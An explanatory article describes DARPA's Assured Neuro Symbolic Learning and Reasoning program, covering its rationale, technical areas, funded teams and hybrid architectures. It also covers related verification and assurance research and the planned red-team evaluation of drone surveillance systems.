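# DARPA's ANSR program: its technical areas and its aims for hybrid neural-symbolic AI

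## Why DARPA started the program in 2022 and how it is organized

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) research program in June 2022. The program pays universities and companies to build artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, develop ways to show that this AI is trustworthy, and test the results on a drone surveillance mission.

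DARPA traces its origin to the launch of Sputnik in 1957 and describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". Its budget was $4.322 billion in fiscal 2026. ANSR is small by comparison, at $19 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). Outside teams do the research, and a program manager at the agency defines the problem they work on. Sandeep Neema was the manager when DARPA (2022) invited proposals in June. Alvaro Velasquez had taken over by that November, when DARPA (2022) interviewed him for its podcast. He had left the agency by June 2025, when his university, CU Boulder, profiled him in *To 'democratize' AI, make it work more like a human brain*.

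### Learned systems, symbolic systems and assurance

A neural network is a program that contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers show it examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to shrink the error, rather than writing rules for it. Velasquez's example for CU Boulder is a network that tells dogs from cats after training on millions of photos. It may well label a new photo of a Weimaraner in a bow tie correctly, but it has learned only the visual patterns that go with each label. Designers of cars and drones use neural networks because they can't write a correct algorithm for every situation a vehicle might meet. But training data can't cover every situation either, as Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* points out.

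Symbolic reasoning means drawing conclusions from explicit statements, rules, programs or equations that people can read and check. A drone might do this with a finite state machine, which lists modes such as "search" and "return to base" and the conditions for switching between them. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), a set of slides for a newer DARPA program, describes a 2015 pilot in which Grosof and colleagues wrote a US banking regulation as logical rules. The software could support each conclusion with a proof that a compliance officer with no training in logic could follow.

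Hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, AI combines neural and symbolic methods. Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, describe it as a long-standing field that remained niche until the success of neural networks revived interest.

Two more terms appear throughout DARPA's writing about ANSR. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "never enter this zone". Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system meets its specification. The evidence might be a mathematical proof, a batch of simulations or a flight test. An assurance case is the structured argument that links this evidence to a particular claim about safety or performance.

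### What DARPA thought was wrong

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the formal call for proposals (HR001122S0039), makes the case for the program in its opening pages. The military wanted machines that could scout, plan and handle logistics with little supervision. In 2016 an advisory board had stressed that this would require trust. By 2022 machine learning and the tools for checking it had improved a great deal, but highly autonomous systems had still not arrived. DARPA attributed this to the limits of learning from data alone.

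DARPA's complaints about learned systems were familiar. They generalize poorly to situations unlike their training data. They are opaque, so nobody can inspect a network and see why it gave a particular answer. They also fail when the input or scene changes, whether the change is natural, such as fog, or hostile, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle to fool the network. DARPA called some of this last weakness "fundamental", citing a theoretical paper titled *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* That seems a little strong, because a proof about certain classes of problem doesn't show that every useful network must fail this way.

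Hand-built symbolic systems have roughly the opposite problem. Engineers can divide them into modules, reuse the parts, and prove things about them. DARPA cited work in which such proofs had hardened critical systems against cyberattack. But these systems handle raw sensor data poorly, because no one knows how to write a rule that identifies "a man carrying a ladder" from a few million pixels. The rules also tend not to cover unforeseen events, and DARPA considered common sense intractable to write down. Its example was Cyc, a long-running project to encode everyday knowledge for computers. Cyc contained millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules, but DARPA still judged it inadequate for many real-world tasks.

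DARPA had already spent several years on making learned systems safe, mostly by checking and monitoring them. Its *Assured Autonomy* program aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers establish provisional safety at design time and software keeps checking it as the vehicle operates and its surroundings change. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first trials. On a small test aircraft, the software detected an obstacle during taxiing and found a way around it. When something obscured the camera feed, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. Another team, at HRL Laboratories, computed the conditions under which a neural network would be unsafe to use, then confirmed in simulation that those conditions led to unsafe behavior.

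The tools could find defects and keep a vehicle out of trouble, but they couldn't repair the network. The only remedy was retraining, which might not remove the defect or help the network generalize. DARPA also wrote that frequent fallbacks to safe modes compromised the mission. Stopping is fine on a taxiway, but a scout that breaks off every few minutes over a hostile city won't map much of it. DARPA gave no figures for how often fallbacks happened, so it is hard to judge the size of the problem. Still, the complaint came from Neema, who was in a position to know because he had managed Assured Autonomy before he opened ANSR.

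### The definition of trustworthy, and two hypotheses

DARPA wanted hybrid systems that would be easier to assure because of how they work inside. It defined a system as trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It withstands perturbations, both the kind that knowledge of the field would suggest and the kind that an adversary would design.
- An assurance framework supports it, by creating and analyzing varied evidence about safety and risk.
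- Its behavior is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness", roughly how well it suits the task.

In the same document, DARPA also described trust, informally, as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task". This fits a bit awkwardly with predictability, which has to be measured against a specification. A commander who orders a drone to watch a district hasn't supplied one, so somebody has to turn the order into statements precise enough to check.

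DARPA offered two hypotheses about why machine learning falls short. One is that learned systems can't take in context and background knowledge. The other is that they treat each data set as independent, when real observations often share an underlying cause that people can understand and model. If a drone's camera loses sight of a truck behind a building, for example, a human observer knows that the truck still exists, that it was heading north, and where the road comes out, but a network that judges each image separately lacks this information.

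Based on these hypotheses, DARPA bet on hybrid AI that acquires symbolic knowledge and reasons with it at scale, and whose neural and symbolic parts correct each other during training. It expected such systems to be more robust, generalize to new situations and yield evidence for assurance. That expectation doesn't follow from the hypotheses, since someone could accept both and still expect a large enough network to learn the background knowledge on its own, given enough data.

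### Would bigger models do instead?

When DARPA started ANSR in 2022, AI companies were improving their models largely by making them bigger, up to hundreds of billions of parameters. DARPA called this trend unsustainable because of the computation and data it required. It said defense users have little data, little computing power and limited access to the cloud, and need systems they can audit and trust in unfamiliar places. It also argued that neither the best machine learning of the time nor symbolic reasoning alone could understand a scene well enough for its surveillance mission. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

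The fullest restatement came in May 2025, in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), including Neema, again called the growth of models "not sustainable". (Scaling laws are observed patterns in how models improve as parameters, data and computation increase.) The paper cited an estimate of $191 million to train one Google model, and put data centers' share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at up to 3.7%, although data centers do much besides AI. It also calculated that a human brain uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, around a four-hundredth of the energy used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. That comparison is less telling than it looks, because a trained model, unlike a brain, can be copied for millions of users.

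The paper's better evidence concerns small models. One hybrid system for off-road driving, which has conservation laws built in, matched the best existing predictions of a vehicle's motion with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. This is impressive, but the physics of that problem is already known, whereas nobody has equations for problems such as predicting what a crowd will do. The paper also describes a system that combines a small language model with a symbolic component to write text under logical constraints. Human judges rated its output more than 30% better than that of the much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

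Velasquez and colleagues also challenged the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human expertise. Their counterexample was AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program that learned from 987,000 replays of games by strong players and did far worse without human strategies. They conceded that this doesn't refute Sutton, because AlphaStar might have found good strategies on its own with more training. They doubted that scaling alone would produce rigorous reasoning, but the studies they relied on date from 2023 and 2024. Despite the paper's title, they ended by calling neuro-symbolic AI "complementary" to scaling. They declared no funding and no competing interests, but two of the eight had run ANSR, and four worked at organizations that DARPA had chosen for it.

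The capability claim now looks weak. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The new scenes matter because poor generalization was one of DARPA's main complaints. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Nearly all the models failed at loading a dishwasher, with a total of five dishes placed in the rack across 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

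Tests on physical robots support the same conclusion. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for a model two months older, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Language models hold the top two places in the ranking behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The closest comparison with hand-built control is a small experiment in Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), which reports 90% success for the older GPT-6 Astra on a test of selecting objects, against 30% for a classical control stack. The experiment covers one robot in a few fixed set-ups, and Toropov's company sells data for AI.

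None of this involves a drone, a city or an opponent, so it doesn't establish that a general model could carry out ANSR's mission. DARPA was also writing about the machine learning of 2022, and may well have been right at the time. But the case for hybrid AI today can't rest on what learned systems are unable to do. The distinction between learned and symbolic systems has also become less clear. The models in the humanoid test wrote and ran code, which is symbolic, and SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes an ANSR project that combines large pretrained models with logic programming.

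The evidence on cost is mixed. Companies kept scaling for four more years, so the trend was sustainable for them, and a military user can license a finished model without paying to train one. But running a model can still be expensive. Toropov paid about $5 per episode, and Playground found that the smartest robot controllers cost the most.

Better scores also leave open the question of onboard computing. A drone has to carry its computer and battery, and an enemy may jam its link to a data center. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on driving robots with language models, attributes the long delays between commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds, but says engineers will probably overcome them. One way around the delay is to have a slow model supervise a fast one. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that models that mostly failed at driving a robot's joints directly could complete real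 tasks by supervising a pretrained controller.

Gains in capability affect DARPA's argument about assurability less than the rest of its case. A result of 61 out of 100 is an average over test scenes, and an operator can't use it to predict which scenes the robot will fail in or how badly. The same would be true of 99 out of 100. DARPA was still making this argument in 2026, when it wrote on the page for *CLARA*, the program that Grosof manages, that systems centered on language models "typically have weak assurance", even with reasoning components attached. This is the agency's judgment, made while promoting its own research, and it doesn't establish that hybrid systems do any better, which ANSR's teams had to show.

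### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas (TAs), to run over three phases and end in a live exercise. Proposers could bid for a single area or for TA1 and TA2 jointly, but for no other combination. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (September 2023) lists the teams below.

| Technical area | Goal | Planned awards | Teams named in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
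| TA1: Algorithms and Architectures | Develop AI that deeply integrates symbolic reasoning with machine learning | Multiple | Carnegie Mellon University; Collins Aerospace; Monash University; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley; University of California, Los Angeles; University of Central Florida; Vanderbilt University |
| TA2: Specification and Assurance | Develop methods for gathering evidence that the AI meets its specifications, and for quantifying mission risk | At most two | Collins Aerospace; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley; Vanderbilt University |
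| TA3: Platforms and Capability Demonstration | Provide the surveillance use case, the platform and the demonstrations | At most two | Systems & Technology Research |
| TA4: Assurance Assays and Evaluation | Attack the assurance claims as a red team, and measure the performance of parts and whole systems | One | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

DARPA had planned at most two awards in TA2 but named four organizations. It listed organizations rather than contracts, so the four may share two awards, or DARPA may have made more awards than it planned. All four also appear under TA1. This overlap makes technical sense, because proving something about a hybrid system requires knowing how it works internally. But it also means that the organizations providing assurance for the algorithms are among those building them. The program therefore relies heavily on the Johns Hopkins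 laboratory for independent evaluation, since it is the only evaluator listed and takes part in no other area.

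## The hybrid architectures the program asked for

DARPA wanted TA1 to combine machine learning and symbolic reasoning "deeply", with feedback in both directions. Engineers already knew how to connect the two in a pipeline, where a neural network labels the objects in a camera image and a rule engine then reasons about the labels. But if the network mistakes a truck for a bus, the rule engine reasons from the wrong label, and its conclusions don't change how the network labels the next truck. DARPA expected the deeper combination to be "vastly superior" to either method alone at perception, planning and control.

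### The training loop and the inference loop

A network can fit its training data without representing the mechanism that produced them, so in the 2022 announcement DARPA sketched a way to search for the mechanism as well. The search needs a stock of "domain primitives", meaning basic pieces such as equations or small program components. Training then goes as follows:

1. Update the network's parameters on the data, as usual.
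2. Search for a combination of primitives that reproduces the data.
3. Combine this symbolic description with the network.
4. Score the combination against the training objective.
5. Repeat until the symbolic description stops changing, at what mathematicians call a fixpoint.

The finished system keeps both the network and the symbolic description. When it receives a new input, a matching inference loop alternates between the two and revises the answer until it is consistent with both. Because the symbolic description is explicit, engineers can write known rules into it and check it against a specification.

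DARPA called this "only a notional approach" and did not prescribe it. The sketch leaves the hardest parts open. DARPA didn't specify how to search the possible combinations, whose number grows very quickly as primitives are added, or how to merge a formula with a network. It also gave no reason to think the loop would always settle.

### A worked example

The following example is the writer's, not DARPA's. A drone sees a car at 0, 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0 meters along a road at seconds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and must predict where the car will be at second 10.

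A network fitted only to these four points can match them perfectly, but they don't constrain its prediction for second 10, because many curves pass through all four. The cubic one puts the car at 79.5 meters.

Now suppose the primitives are numbers, time, addition and multiplication. The search finds the one-line program "position = 2 × time", which fits every observation to within 0.1 meters and predicts 20 meters at second 10. In the combined system, the formula accounts for the trend and the network accounts for the remaining errors, which might come from camera shake. The next search returns the same formula, so the loop stops. As long as something keeps the network's corrections small, the prediction stays near 20 meters.

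The system uses the inference loop at second 4, when the network places the car at 11 meters but the formula predicts 8. It checks the image again around 8 meters and finds the car there, next to a similar one that the network had mistaken for it. If it had found nothing, it would have had to re-evaluate the formula.

The example fails if the car turns. Suppose it turns right into a side street at second 5 without changing speed. By second 10 it is 10 meters along the main road and 10 meters down the side street, about 14 meters from where the formula puts it. If the primitives don't include a turn, the search can't find the right description. The loop can still stop, because the best available straight-line formula may stop changing even though it is wrong. Or the network might compensate for the error, so that the combined system fits the observations but the formula that people read no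 longer describes what the system does.

### What generalization and interpretability depend on

DARPA expected hybrid systems to generalize because a mechanism often holds in places where surface patterns don't. This assumes that the primitives can express the mechanism, that the search finds the right one, and that the mechanism still operates in the new situation. The four observations fit "2 × time until second 4, then stop" just as well as "2 × time". A preference for shorter formulas would rule out the longer one, even though cars sometimes stop. Background knowledge helps because a map showing a side street or a traffic light would be grounds for including turns and stops in the search.

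Hybrid systems are meant to be interpretable because people can read equations and programs. That helps only if the symbolic part determines what the system does, which it doesn't if the network has learned to account for the car's turn instead. The symbols also have to mean what the reader thinks they mean. *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, a 2025 slide deck by Susmit Jha, who directs SRI's neuro-symbolic research group, gives an example in which they don't. One model reports that a person in military gear is ready to take a "shot", meaning a photograph. Another is only 30% sure that the person is holding a gun. The system concludes that the person is a threat. Every step is in plain English, but the system has confused two senses of "shot" and dropped the 30% probability.

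### The research challenges

DARPA named three problems for TA1, and invited proposers to add others:

- Extracting symbols from networks. A network that tracks cars may already represent speed somewhere in its internal values. The task is to get that out as an explicit statement that a reasoning program can combine with other knowledge, such as a map.
- Cueing networks from context. If the system knows that dust is blowing across a road, it should use this to choose between competing explanations of a blurred shape, and to adapt the network's parameters or even its structure.
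- Reasoning jointly and repeatedly over both representations, as in the inference loop, instead of passing a result from one to the other once.

DARPA listed several forms the knowledge could take: first-order logic (statements about objects and their relations), linear temporal logic (statements about what must hold over time), differential equations, finite state machines, graphs and visual concepts. A drone might need several at once, with an equation for the car's motion, a graph for the streets and temporal logic for the rule "never enter this zone". DARPA wanted algorithms that worked with diverse forms, partly so that TA2's assurance teams could analyze them with existing tools.

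The program also expected teams to build separate hybrid algorithms for perception, planning and control, and asked for architectures that could combine many of them. These could be federated, roughly as a group of peers, or hierarchical, with some algorithms above others. For both kinds, proposers had to explain how they would monitor and regulate each algorithm, because a single wrong label can affect more parts of a larger system.

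### The two results DARPA cited

DARPA's confidence rested on two earlier studies. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, worked on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and may therefore crash a robot while learning. Their system, REVEL, pairs a neural network with a "shield", a simple controller made of linear rules. Whenever the network proposes an action, REVEL computes everything that could happen next under a worst-case model of the environment. If all the outcomes lie in a region where the shield can provably keep the robot safe, the robot takes the network's action. Otherwise the shield takes over. In symbols, for a state s, network f, shield g, worst-case model P# and safe region φ:

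```
if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ then f(s) else g(s)
```

REVEL trains by repeating three steps. It copies the shield into a network, improves that network by reinforcement learning, then searches for a new shield that imitates the improved network as closely as possible while remaining provably safe. This resembles DARPA's training loop, with linear rules as the primitives. The method is practical because REVEL has to verify only the shield. The best verification tools of the time couldn't check even one of the study's networks within half an hour.

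Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems, such as driving within a speed limit and steering around an obstacle. Two standard methods, DDPG and CPO, each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten. CPO is designed for safe learning, yet it averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum task. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations, and it performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven problems. But it needed a lot of computation, spending an average of 87% of its time building shields on the eight problems with harder safety rules.

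The paper doesn't test DARPA's claim that this approach also stays crash-free "in an unknown environment". The researchers built the worst-case model and the first shield by hand for each problem, and the guarantee covers a limited number of time steps. If the environment does something outside the model, the proof no longer applies. This is a serious gap for a program about unfamiliar cities, and Anderson and colleagues listed the fixed model as a limitation.

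The other study is closer to the inference loop. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) estimates the position and orientation of household objects from images that include depth. A neural network called DenseFusion provides the first estimate. 3DP3 then describes the scene as a set of objects with known shapes, some of them resting flat on others. It renders the depth image the scene would produce and compares it with the real one. It tries changes, such as shifting a clamp or laying it flat on a box, and tends to keep those that explain the real image better.

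When an estimate had to be within half a centimeter to count as correct, 3DP3 was more accurate than DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 types of object in 2,949 real images, equal on one and worse on three. It got the bowl right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the network, and the large clamp 68% of the time, compared with 25%. DARPA's summary, an improvement of 30–40% "in several cases", is fair. But with an allowed error of two centimeters, the two methods were never more than five percentage points apart. Reasoning about which objects touch contributed less than the rendering did. Without that reasoning, 3DP3 still got the bowl right 87% of the time.

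Gothoskar and colleagues also tested 3DP3 without DenseFusion's first guess, on 2,000 synthetic images of harder scenes, and it was more accurate than the network on most of them. The results were mixed for partly hidden objects, which a drone over a city would often see. For a half-hidden cracker box, the network was accurate to within half a centimeter 59% of the time, compared with 37% for 3DP3. 3DP3 also ran about 20 times slower than the network, and the researchers did not use its corrections to improve the network's training. DARPA therefore had one precedent for each loop, but neither study combined the two loops, and people had supplied the basic vocabulary in both.

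### What the teams pursued

DARPA suggested several methods to proposers, including mirror descent, the basis of REVEL, and generative models, the basis of 3DP3. SRI took up another suggestion, hierarchical predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs from the prediction.

SRI calls its ANSR system TrinityNS and reports $5.4 million in funding for it. The system appears to build on TrinityAI, which SRI developed from 2017 to 2024 with money from several agencies. TrinityAI has three layers: neural networks that recognize objects at the bottom, large multimodal models in the middle, and logic programming at the top. The higher layers use context to predict what the lower ones should find. Jha adds in *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI* that each layer should output a probability distribution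 instead of a single decision, so that the system can measure how much the layers disagree.

Jha's slides compare TrinityAI with a standard image network on partly hidden objects, mostly people and vehicles. At 50% occlusion, the standard network's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.2%, while TrinityAI's fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. This is good evidence of robustness, though not for every kind of object. On bicycles, TrinityAI's accuracy fell from 66% to 31%, and the standard network's fell to 2%. TrinityAI's drop barely affected its overall accuracy because bicycles made up 1% of the data. TrinityAI also had other funders, so these results can't be credited to ANSR alone.

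Information flows both up and down while TrinityAI interprets a scene, so the system is more than a pipeline. Jha doesn't describe a training loop in which the logic and the networks change each other. He also calls the lack of quantitative reasoning a "key limitation" of SRI's approach, which is a little surprising for a system with a symbolic layer.

Since 2024 SRI has been moving from this hierarchy to a group of cooperating agents called SANSHA, which ANSR partly funds. Each neural or symbolic model has a standard interface through which the others can call it. A language model splits a complex task into simpler ones for the other models, and the system checks whether their conclusions agree. Large pretrained models now sit at the top, where TrinityAI had logic, and use reasoning engines as tools. Jha attributes the change to these models' longer context and better reasoning. SANSHA fits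 the federated arrangement that DARPA allowed, but it looks less deeply integrated than TrinityAI because its agents mainly exchange conclusions.

Some ANSR money has gone into components. *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2025), which probably comes from UCLA, and *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) both credit the program. A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that represents a probability distribution, arranged so that a computer can calculate many probabilities exactly. Two papers on language models, *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) and *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026), credit the same award as the first circuit paper.

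Exact probabilities can help make a language model follow rules. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), which is not confirmed as ANSR work, uses a finite automaton that accepts only sentences meeting a hard constraint, such as containing certain keywords. A smaller model, trained to imitate the language model, looks ahead to estimate which next words could still lead to an acceptable sentence. The same look-ahead method can steer tone, and it cut the maximum toxicity score of GPT-2, a small, older language model, from 0.254 to 0.015 with similar fluency. Because the rules influence each word as the model writes, they are more tightly coupled to the model than if they were only used to check finished text. But the influence is one-way, since people write the rules and the language model never revises them.

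UniPred, a system from Carnegie Mellon, comes closest to DARPA's training loop, although ANSR is not confirmed as its funder. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how it invents the symbols that a robot plans with. A language model proposes a symbol, such as "hand empty", and predicts which actions change it. For instance, picking up a toy should make "hand empty" false, and pushing a box should not change it. UniPred then trains a small network to find a feature of the robot's observations that behaves this way, without anyone labeling the observations. If the prediction was wrong, no feature fits well and the network's error stays high. UniPred returns that error to the language model as a score, and the language model proposes something else.

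Across four simulated domains, UniPred solved 94.2% of held-out tasks when the language model refined its proposals repeatedly, but only 25.0% when it made a single set of proposals without refining them. Removing the numerical score, while still telling the language model which proposals had passed, slowed learning but left success unchanged.

UniPred also generalized in roughly the way DARPA had hoped. In one domain it learned to plan observations for two satellites and two targets, then succeeded 95.2% of the time when tested on three of each. A purely neural policy fell from 92.4% on the smaller problems to 11.6% on the larger ones. On a real robot clearing a table, UniPred scored 0.777, where 1 means finishing every task at the first attempt. A person choosing each action for the same robot scored 0.872.

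Most of UniPred's remaining failures on the real robot came from networks that made errors in situations unlike their training data, so the weakness that DARPA complained about in 2022 persists in the part that supplies the symbols. The comparison is also dated, because it tested UniPred against small networks trained on demonstrations and planners based on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the language models that can now control a simulated humanoid. UniPred also started with its goals, the types of object and a fixed list of actions, which are much easier to specify for a table of toys than for a city.

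## How trust was to be shown and tested

DARPA required TA2's teams to build a case that a hybrid system meets its specification, and TA4's evaluator to try to refute that case. The evaluator can catch mistaken assumptions that a team checking only its own work could easily miss. It also learns more from attacking a precise claim than from looking for crashes at random.

### Mapping where a system is safe

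TA2's work began once a hybrid system had been through training. DARPA wanted the teams to:

1. Translate the system into a form that mathematical tools can analyze, such as a state machine or a set of equations.
2. Check the translation against the specifications, some of which change with the mission. A commander might add a no-fly zone while the drone is in the air.
3. Map the "assured region", where the evidence shows that the system meets its specification, and the "regions of no-assurance", where it doesn't.
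4. Enlarge the assured region by changing the specification, the system's parameters or both.
5. Estimate the risk in the regions of no assurance, and reduce it.

DARPA included the last step because it doubted that anyone could analyze all of a hybrid system's behavior in advance. It also asked for an assured region as large as possible relative to the "expected mission region", the situations that the specifications imply the drone will face. Without that comparison, a team could report a large assured region that consists mostly of easy conditions, such as calm weather over empty fields.

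This plan is in some tension with TA1. If a network and a set of rules keep correcting each other, an error can pass back and forth between them, and studying either part alone may miss it. DARPA listed these feedback effects among the problems TA2 had to handle.

### A drone in a windy street

An example with invented numbers shows how the regions work. A drone flies down the middle of a street 20 meters wide, so it has 10 meters on each side. Wind pushes it sideways by up to one meter for each meter per second of wind speed, and winds may reach 10 meters per second during the mission.

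Suppose the specification is "never come within 5 meters of a building". The drone can drift 5 meters before it breaks the rule, so the assured region covers winds of up to 5 meters per second, or half the expected range. If the commander relaxes the rule to 2 meters, the drone can drift 8 meters and the assured region extends to winds of 8 meters per second. The region grows because the weaker rule is easier to satisfy, even though the drone has not improved.

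The 2-meter rule leaves a smaller safety margin. If a balcony that isn't on the map sticks out 3 meters, a drone that obeys the 5-meter rule still misses it by at least 2 meters, but one that obeys the 2-meter rule can hit it, even though the proof about walls is still valid. Improving the drone would preserve the larger margin. With a controller that halves the drift, it would satisfy the original 5-meter rule in winds of up to 10 meters per second, the whole expected range.

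With the original drone and the original rule, winds between 5 and 10 meters per second fall in the region of no assurance. The drone may follow the rule in those winds, but there is no proof that it will. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of such winds, and simulated flights in them break the rule 2% of the time, the risk is 0.2% per flight. The operator can accept that risk, wait for calmer weather or pick wider streets. This assumes that the drone can detect which region it is in. Wind is easy to measure, but no instrument measures how unfamiliar a street scene is to a neural network.

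### Translating and checking a hybrid system

In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) carried out the first two steps at Vanderbilt for a very simple drone. It isn't clear that ANSR paid for the work. The drone moves one square at a time across a grid with obstacles. A behavior tree, a branching set of rules, decides when it needs a new target, and a neural network chooses the direction. The researchers' software translates both into input for a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach.

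The researchers tried three ways of translating the network. The first used floating-point arithmetic and was too inefficient. The second reproduced the network's calculations with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. The third replaced the network with a table of its outputs for every possible input. For a network of 300 neurons, the model checker took more than 150 seconds to prove from the fixed-point version that the drone never enters an obstacle, but only 0.07 seconds using the table. When the researchers used a flawed network, the checker produced the exact path that led to a crash, which is a good starting point for repairing the network.

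On a larger grid, with 6.25 million combinations of drone and target positions, the checker proved in under 30 seconds that the drone never hits an obstacle. After an hour, it still had not proved that the drone always reaches its target, and the researchers stopped it. This matters for ANSR because a drone can avoid every obstacle without completing its mission, for example by never moving, and DARPA had complained that earlier assurance tools protected the vehicle at the expense of the mission.

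The table method can't work with a camera, because nobody can list every possible image. Even aircraft collision avoidance was difficult for it, so the researchers modeled a simplified version of a real system. Both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and their positions were checked only every six seconds, so the model could miss a collision between checks. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and said it couldn't support claims about the real system.

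For systems that rely on cameras, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) divides the operating conditions into scenarios, measures how the perception network performs on data from each, and replaces the network in the system model with a compact table of probabilities. Its case studies are a system that guides airplanes along taxiways and a simulated model car. This method makes the analysis manageable, but the reliability of its conclusions depends on the data. For example, a result about flying in fog depends on how closely the recorded fog resembles the fog during the flight.

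ANSR partly funded a Berkeley project on changing specifications. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that takes its objective as input, in the form of a finite automaton, so an operator can supply a new objective at run time. The proof concerns the method for turning automata into numbers the network can use, and supports learning an optimal policy across many objectives. Even an optimal policy can fail at a hard task, so a team would still have to work out where the new objective is achievable and safe.

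The program was also one of many funders of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), which compares tools for proving properties of neural networks. Its funding came under the same contract number as Vanderbilt's ANSR project. Specialized tools like these might help with the scaling problem. Serbinowska and colleagues suggest using them to prove facts about the network, then giving the model checker only those facts.

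### Adding up different kinds of evidence

One of the main challenges DARPA set for TA2 was to combine proofs, test results and other evidence in one assurance case. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest method for doing this. The researchers come from Berkeley and two other universities, and again it isn't clear whether ANSR supported them.

The researchers' main example is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car in front. It has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one must be accurate. The researchers prove this and simulate only the remaining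 conditions. For the same amount of computing, they get a stronger guarantee than they would by testing the whole car under all conditions.

To combine results, suppose tests show that part A works with probability at least p1, at confidence c1, and part B works with probability at least p2, at confidence c2. Then:

```
P(A and B both work) ≥ p1 + p2 − 1, at confidence c1 × c2
```

If two parts each work 99% of the time, at 99.9% confidence, the guarantee for the two together is 98% at 99.8% confidence. With ten such parts, the guaranteed probability falls to 90%. This bound is cautious because it holds however the failures coincide, but it shows why each component in a drone with dozens of them must be far more reliable than the drone as a whole. A proof counts as a probability of 1, so adding proofs doesn't lower the guarantee.

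The guarantee applies to the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. They also assume, without measuring it, that the brakes slow the car as required at least 99% of the time. The software records which conclusions depend on which assumptions, so a reviewer can see which assumptions to check.

Proofs are also getting faster to write. The researchers wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took "significant time". Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) wrote the proofs for a drone example of similar complexity in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them. If that continues, the hard part of assurance will be choosing the right specification and translating the system faithfully, neither of which a proof checker can verify.

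### The red team

The Johns Hopkins laboratory, TA4's evaluator, was to develop a test harness, software that puts a system through controlled scenarios and measures what it does. The harness was to include AI that generates attacks. The laboratory was also to evaluate the program's technology, using benchmarks for individual perception, planning and control algorithms, and mission-specific measures for complete systems.

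DARPA wanted attacks designed for hybrid AI, including ways to deceive its learned parts, and it wanted the evaluator to consider the full expected mission region. It particularly emphasized "semantic variations", which change what is happening in a scene instead of adding noise to the image. If the training scenarios show trucks driving in a convoy, the evaluator might change the vehicle types or how they move. A system that has learned what a convoy is should cope with these changes better than one that has learned how the training scenes look.

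An assured region gives the evaluator a definite claim to refute. If the system breaks even one rule inside the region, then the proof, the translation or an assumption is wrong. A single failure outside the region doesn't refute the risk estimate, but many failures would discredit it. In the windy street, 10 violations in 100 flights would be very hard to reconcile with the estimate of 2%. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how well the evaluator searched.

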